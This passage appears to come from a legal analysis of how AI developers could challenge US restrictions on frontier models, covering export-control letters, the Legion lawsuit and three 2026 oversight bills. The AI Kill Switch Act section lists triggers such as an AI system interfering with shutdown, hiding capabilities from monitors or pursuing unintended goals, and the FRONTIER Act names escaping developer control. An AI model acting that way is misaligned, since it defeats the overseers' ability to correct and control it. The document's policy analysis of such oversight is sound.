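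The justices ruled against them 6–3. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that they had tried to "dress up a typical statutory-authority argument as an ultra vires claim". Such a claim succeeds only if the agency acted entirely outside its powers and "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. He also quoted an appeals court's description of these claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Two legal experts thought the ruling might limit challenges to illegal executive action more generally, according to Farah's *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (2025).

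The D.C. Circuit had already applied a similar test to export controls. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on a list of foreign companies that generally may not receive American exports. The department had concluded that the mill used forced labor, which the company denied. Changji argued that Congress had told the department to list companies for reasons such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, but had not mentioned human rights there. Katsas (2022), writing for a unanimous panel in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, rejected the argument. He relied on a catch-all clause in ECRA that lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary to carry out" the statute unless the law otherwise prohibits it.

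Much of that opinion would hurt an AI developer's case. The government could use the same catch-all clause to defend a control on hosted models, and the developer would have to find a law that forbids the control. Changji had also cited a bill that would have added human-rights abuses to the provision. The House and Senate had passed different versions of it, but Katsas replied that an unenacted bill cannot create a clear legal command. The same reasoning would defeat an argument based on the Remote Access Security Act, which in an ordinary case would be one of the better arguments against the June letter.

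He also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an ultra vires claim. That matters because the rules on military intelligence and on what counts as a release are in BIS's regulations.

The best ultra vires argument against the June letter was probably that Lutnick used section 4817 before the President had identified any emerging technology through the process the statute itself requires. The government would answer that Lutnick also cited section 744.22, which requires no such process.

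A developer could instead ignore the letter and raise its arguments as a defendant, as the Spawrs did over their laser mirrors. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the export needed a license. But a willful violation of ECRA carries up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would risk that to test an argument about what counts as an "export".

### The same demand under other laws

If BIS revived its 2024 plan for quarterly reports under the DPA, a developer could sue under the APA and argue that the DPA does not cover safety tests. The DPA replaces the APA's rulemaking procedure with its own, which normally requires at least 30 days of public comment, but it leaves the APA's sections on court review in place. The laboratories that defeated the FDA's rule on diagnostic tests brought this kind of suit. They had to show that the FDA had misread the law, but not that the mistake was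 extreme.

| Basis of the demand | Main route to court | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Constitutional or ultra vires claim | A violation of the Constitution, or of a clear command in a statute |
| DPA or FDA rule | APA suit | That the statute does not support the rule, or that the agency broke procedure or reasoned badly |
| Agency action under IEEPA | APA suit, as in the TikTok case | The same, though judges rarely question whether an emergency exists |
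| Executive order alone | Suit against the officials who enforce it, as in *Youngstown* | That neither a statute nor the Constitution supports the order |

### The Legion lawsuit

On 23 June 2026, eleven days after Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, Legion LegalTech sued in the federal district court in Washington over the letter. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its platform depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it could not later regain the ground it was losing to competitors.

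Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. It claimed that the letter exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the letter and to issue a preliminary injunction blocking enforcement during the case.

Section 4821 would have been an immediate obstacle to the APA claim. Legion also invoked IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, according to the Harvard Law Review, but Lutnick had not cited IEEPA. That left the ECRA claim, which Legion would have had to present as an ultra vires claim.

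Anthropic did not join the suit. When The Next Web asked for comment, the company pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement a week after Legion sued. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. A plaintiff that withdraws this early can normally sue again, so Legion could probably return to court if the department restored the requirement.

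### Could a customer sue at all?

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. A developer that receives a letter requiring review can easily show this, but a customer has to show that it was harmed by an order addressed to another company.

Legion's injury was clear. The government could have argued that the letter restricted only foreign users and that Anthropic had chosen to switch the models off for everyone. That argument would have been weak even against a company with only American staff, because courts accept harm that comes from someone else's predictable reaction, and Anthropic had no practical way to separate its users. It would have been weaker still against Legion, because the letter covered its Canadian programmers directly. A ruling for Legion would also probably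 have helped it, since Anthropic clearly wanted to turn the models back on.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025) supports this view. Fuel producers challenged the federal approval of California's emissions rules for cars. The rules bound only carmakers, but the Court found that the producers had standing because cleaner cars would predictably reduce fuel sales.

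Customers have a harder time suing when the government makes a request instead of issuing an order. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing for an injunction, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate content. A customer waiting for GPT-5.6 would have had better evidence, because OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting the launch at the government's request. But the government could still argue that OpenAI made the decision.

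If BIS blocks a model before its release, there may be no customer who can sue. Legion had a contract and a product built on Fable 5, but future customers of an unreleased model have neither. They may not know the model exists, because BIS does not publish its letters. The developer, and perhaps its foreign engineers, may be the only ones who both know about the order and have standing to challenge it.

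### When the government backs down

A lawsuit can also become moot, meaning the court has no dispute left to decide. A claim for damages can prevent this, but the federal government has not generally agreed to pay companies for business they lose because of an unlawful order. Legion therefore had little left to ask for once Anthropic's models were back online.

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, had a much longer dispute over export rules. In 2012 it posted files that let people make plastic guns on 3-D printers. The next year the State Department told the company that it might have exported technical data without permission, and the company took the files down. It sued in 2015, settled in 2018, and added the department to a new lawsuit in November 2020. The department had already issued a rule transferring control of the files to the Commerce Department, but a court order in another case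 delayed the transfer until 2021. After that, the State Department no longer regulated the files. Pitman (2023) dismissed the claims for an injunction as moot in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*. Almost ten years after the department's first warning, the company still had no final ruling on whether the department's controls were lawful.

Courts make an exception for "voluntary cessation", so a defendant cannot avoid a ruling by stopping the challenged conduct when someone sues and resuming it later. Judge Pitman found that this exception did not apply, because the State Department had published its rule ten months before it became a defendant and had been working on the change since 2015. He also thought final rules would be hard to reverse.

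Legion would have had a better answer, because Lutnick withdrew the requirement after Legion sued, needed no public rule to do it, and reserved the right to restore it. Legion could also have cited *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which a man sued over being on the government's No Fly List. The government removed him and said it would not put him back on the list based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue because the removal and that assurance did not show that the government would not act the same way again.

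The government would have said that it withdrew the requirement because Anthropic had fixed the flaw, not because of the lawsuit. A judge might still have let the case continue, but Legion had its model back and little reason to keep paying lawyers.

### How would a judge read the statute?

For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, a federal agency had made herring fishermen pay up to about $710 a day for observers on their boats, though the statute did not clearly give it that power. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view.

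This clearly helps a developer that faces a demand under the DPA. It may do little for a developer that receives an export letter, because Roberts relied on section 706 of the APA, from which export control is exempt. That developer could answer that Roberts also drew on the courts' much older duty to interpret the law. But in *Changji*, two years before *Loper Bright*, Katsas described ultra vires review as even more favorable to the agency than *Chevron*. If that standard still holds, the end of *Chevron* has widened the gap in deference between export cases and ordinary ones.

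A judge who reads a statute independently may still side with the government. Katsas also wrote the September 2026 decision that upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. The law in that case covered the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product. He held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude, in the plain meaning of the word, by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

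The developer's other main argument would be the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had used a rarely invoked section of the Clean Air Act to set emissions limits that would have pushed utilities from coal toward gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the agency needed "clear congressional authorization" for such a significant power, which Congress had repeatedly declined to grant.

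A developer would argue that *West Virginia* applies because the Commerce Department found a licensing power over AI models in a clause it had never used before. This argument is stronger against a permanent, industry-wide review than against a letter that restricted two products for 18 days. It also fits awkwardly with an ultra vires claim, because *West Virginia* requires the agency to show that Congress clearly granted the power, while *Changji* requires the challenger to show that Congress clearly forbade the action.

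Government lawyers would add that courts should defer to the executive on national security and foreign affairs. Katsas treated this in *Changji* as an additional layer of deference on top of the ultra vires standard. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a 2025 case that the major questions doctrine does not suit these subjects, because Congress usually means to give the President wide discretion over them. (Only three justices relied on the doctrine in the tariff case, *Learning Resources*.)

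Courts have the most reason to defer to the executive branch on predictions, such as whether Chinese military intelligence would benefit from a model. Judges are at least as able as the Commerce Secretary to decide what "export" means. The case for deference is weaker still if the order stops a company from releasing a model to Americans inside the United States.

### Why a developer might not sue

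Anthropic was already suing the government in two courts over the Pentagon's blacklist when Lutnick's letter arrived, but it chose to negotiate over the letter and had both models back in less than three weeks. The two courts ruled about six and seven months after the Pentagon acted, and one of the cases was still open in late November. A frontier model may be obsolete by the time a court rules. A preliminary injunction could come within weeks, but the developer would have to persuade a judge that it was likely to win, and the ultra vires test makes that difficult.

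Developers also depend on the officials they would be suing. They may need licenses for foreign customers or engineers, and most large developers want federal contracts. BIS can hurt a company just by processing its license applications slowly. After receiving its own letter from BIS in 2022, Nvidia designed a slower chip that it could sell in China instead of suing.

Fear of retaliation may also deter developers from suing. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting from the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the Pentagon's blacklist, described the contractor's choice as "Agree to the Secretary’s demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked for a rehearing.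 The ruling concerns military purchasing, but a developer deciding whether to challenge the Commerce Department would surely consider it.

A long hold could make a developer more willing to sue, because a company that could not sell its main product for six months would have much less to lose. The government can therefore avoid most lawsuits by keeping its restrictions short and lifting them once the developer makes concessions.

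As a result, courts have decided very little. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the Ninth Circuit could rehear Bernstein's case or the Sixth Circuit could rule on Junger's. No developer is known to have challenged the 2024 DPA survey, and Legion dropped its suit. The D.C. Circuit's demanding test for export cases comes from suits by companies in very different positions, such as a Chinese mill accused of using forced labor, but it would apply equally to a San Francisco developer.

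Officials can cite the June letter as a BIS action that no court has condemned. If BIS sent more such letters and Congress let them stand, the government could eventually argue that Congress had acquiesced, as it argued in *Dames & Moore*. A single letter that lasted 18 days adds little to that argument, which would be much stronger after ten unchallenged letters over several years.

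## What would the bills in Congress add?

Congress could settle most of these disputes by stating in a statute what the government may demand of a developer. No such bill had become law by early December 2026, but three from July 2026 would do this in very different ways.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill supplies the text for one part of a broader draft they had already released. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, put forward the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.

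On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The table gives the terms of Warner's July bill, which may differ from those of the bill Cruz blocked.

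| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Secure A.I. Development Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | Built with over $100 million of computing power, by a provider earning at least $500 million a year from them | Highly capable at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health |
| Demand | Reports, outside audits and an emergency hold | Incident reports, a working off switch and shutdown after an incident | Access, including the weights |
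| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | NIST identifies violations; the Attorney General enforces |
| Standard for a hold | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" has occurred | No power to hold |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None on the order | Access at least 21 days before release |
| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | No special provision |
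| Penalty | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if willful | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | At least $100,000 a day |
| Last known step | Introduced July 2026 | Introduced July 2026 | Put forward July 2026; Cruz blocked Warner's later bill |

### Access without a hold

Warner's July bill would require a developer to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center a frontier model's weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA would also let critical infrastructure operators test the model against their own systems before its public release, which would give them the kind of early warning that Ball and Frazier argued for.

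The 21-day wait resembles the waiting period in the 1938 drug law, except that the government could not block the model's release at the end. The NSA would send the developer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, calls this a "mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". If testers found on the 20th day that a model could shut down a power grid, nothing in the bill would stop the developer from releasing it two days later.

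A developer that skipped the checkpoint would get seven days' notice before the Attorney General acted. It could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. Otherwise it would be fined for each day the model stayed available without the NSA's guidance. The bill sets no deadline for that guidance, so a developer that came forward too late might keep paying while it waited for guidance it wouldn't have to follow. The minimum fine comes to about $36.5 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue could afford, but the bill sets no maximum.

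The range of models the bill would cover is also uncertain. A new board at NIST would determine which capabilities count as dangerous, but the bill does not require anyone to rule on a particular model before the 21 days begin, so the developer would have to judge its own unreleased model. A threshold based on computing operations is much easier to apply, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

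### The emergency hold

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would mostly receive reports, and private firms would do the close inspection. Every developer of a covered model would have to publish a report by launch that includes the results of its own assessments of catastrophic risk. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.

The strictest rules would apply to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They would have to hire a verification firm licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to their records, staff and systems. The firm would report to a new under secretary at Commerce at least every six months. A developer would not need the firm's approval to launch a model.

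Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, including before release. He would first have to find a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to involve certain behavior by the model, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

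The process would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he decides in writing that the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and he has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
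3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions in place, he must issue a final order that sets out his facts and reasons.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. He can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings each time and no limit on the number of renewals.

A developer could then challenge the final order in court under the same test as in an ordinary APA suit, without the ultra vires claim it would need to challenge an export-control letter.

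But no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. He could block a launch for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it in court. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic lasted only 18 days. The bill preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. A developer that accused him of retaliation would have to show that its claim falls within that exception, though judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring all judicial review of a constitutional claim. If releasing a model counts as speech, 45 days without judicial review would also be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*.

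The FRONTIER Act would also take power away from the executive branch. Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used any other means to restrict a model on that ground, the developer could sue.

It is less clear that this clause would have stopped the June letter. Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get hold of Anthropic's models, and the government could have argued that this was a ground other than catastrophic risk. Anthropic could have answered that officials were worried about hacking, and that the clause applies whenever catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason. A judge would have had to decide what motivated the letter.

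### Shutting down a model after an incident

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text of the AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that one of these things had happened outside structured testing:

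- the system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended

The bill therefore provides for a recall and would rarely hold back a new model. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 probably would not have qualified, because they were testing the model and nobody reported any serious damage. The bill also applies only to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar means. A developer that only published open weights would not be covered, and could not switch off other people's copies.

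An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so the department might have to suspend certain accounts before shutting down the whole system. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied.

### What existing law does not supply

The reports are the least new part of these bills, because the DPA could already support a demand for many of the same test results. The DPA does not, however, let the government make a developer follow a safety framework, hire a licensed verifier or build an off switch.

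Warner's July bill would let the government compel access to an unreleased model, even one the developer plans to offer only to Americans. To get that access under existing law, the government would have to stretch the word "property" in the DPA or attach a testing condition to an export license. The FRONTIER Act would let the government put a hold on a domestic launch, for which no existing statute gives a sound basis. It would also require written reasons and set time limits, neither of which an export-control letter needs.

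Neither bill combines the power to test a model with the power to stop its release. Warner's bill would not let the NSA delay a release even if its testers found a serious danger. Under the House bill, the Secretary could stop a launch but could not make the developer let government staff test the model. The under secretary could order the largest developers to undergo an extra assessment by their verifier, but for a smaller company the department would have to rely on the company's reports or on outside information.

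### What should a statute contain?

Days before the Commerce Department restricted his company's models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model. He would require both a third-party assessment that the model presented "unacceptable risks" and protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein, who quotes the proposal, likewise thinks Congress should set proper standards and a defined process if the government is going to control whether models are available.

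The FRONTIER Act is fairly close to Amodei's proposal, since a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But the Secretary could also act without a referral. The bill's standard is harder to meet than Amodei's standard of unacceptable risk, because a risk can be unacceptable long before it is imminent.

The Center for American Progress also accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict models. It wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, whatever authority the president uses. It calls the two House bills early attempts at some of these checks. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to notify congressional committees within three days of an order and to publish final orders, but it would not give Congress a vote.

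A congressional override would be difficult to design because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions without sending a bill to the President, who could veto it. Congress would need two-thirds majorities to lift a restriction the President supported. Congress could avoid this by making every order expire after a few months unless it extended the order by law.

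R Street, a free-market think tank, is far more skeptical of government control. It calls the June letter the "mandatory preclearance regime" that Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed. It argues that all software has flaws that need patching, that officials could use this power against any company they found inconvenient, and that foreign customers will look for suppliers the US government cannot cut off. It also asks for "durable and predictable" frameworks, which a statute could provide better than a letter. But R Street warns that every later administration would inherit the power, and that concern applies to a statutory power too, especially one that a Secretary could use for 45 days without going before a judge.

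Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced models to install an off switch that they, not the government, would operate. Senator Rand Paul still blocked it on 16 September, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). He asked whether doctors would have to build an off switch into software for analyzing prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first.

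### What does an unpassed bill prove?

A new Congress begins in January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses and must be reintroduced and start again. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Sources told Gold (2026), for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance before 2027. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

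If the bills lapse, a developer could argue that Congress considered giving the executive branch power over frontier models and decided against it. Courts usually give that kind of argument little weight. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), a federal agency that insures pensions had ordered a bankrupt steelmaker to take back responsibility for its pension plans. A lower court ruled against the agency, partly because Congress had considered but not passed a provision expressly giving it power over the kind of replacement plans the company had set up. The Supreme Court ruled for the agency, explaining that Congress's inaction supports "several equally tenable inferences", one of which is that existing law already covers the matter.

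Section 8 of the proposed FRONTIER Act can plausibly be read two ways. A developer could cite it as a sign that the Commerce Department has no power to hold back a model today. The department could cite the section's exclusivity clause as a sign that it does, since there would be little reason to rule out other means if officials had none. Neither reading is strong evidence of what Congress meant when it passed the export-control statute in 2018.

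The blocked Senate bill is even weaker evidence. It failed because one senator, Cruz, objected to a shortcut, so the Senate never voted on it. Cruz was also negotiating his own AI safety bill, so his objection doesn't show that he opposed federal review of models, let alone that the Senate did. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act is stronger evidence because a majority of one chamber took a position.

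Congress's failure to act can matter when it lasts for years and members clearly know about the dispute. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the tax authorities' decision to deny tax exemptions to racially discriminatory schools. It took into account that Congress had held hearings, let 13 bills to reverse the policy die over 12 years, and passed a related law consistent with the policy. In *Brown & Williamson*, the Court gave similar weight to Congress's tobacco laws. Congress has no comparable record on frontier models.
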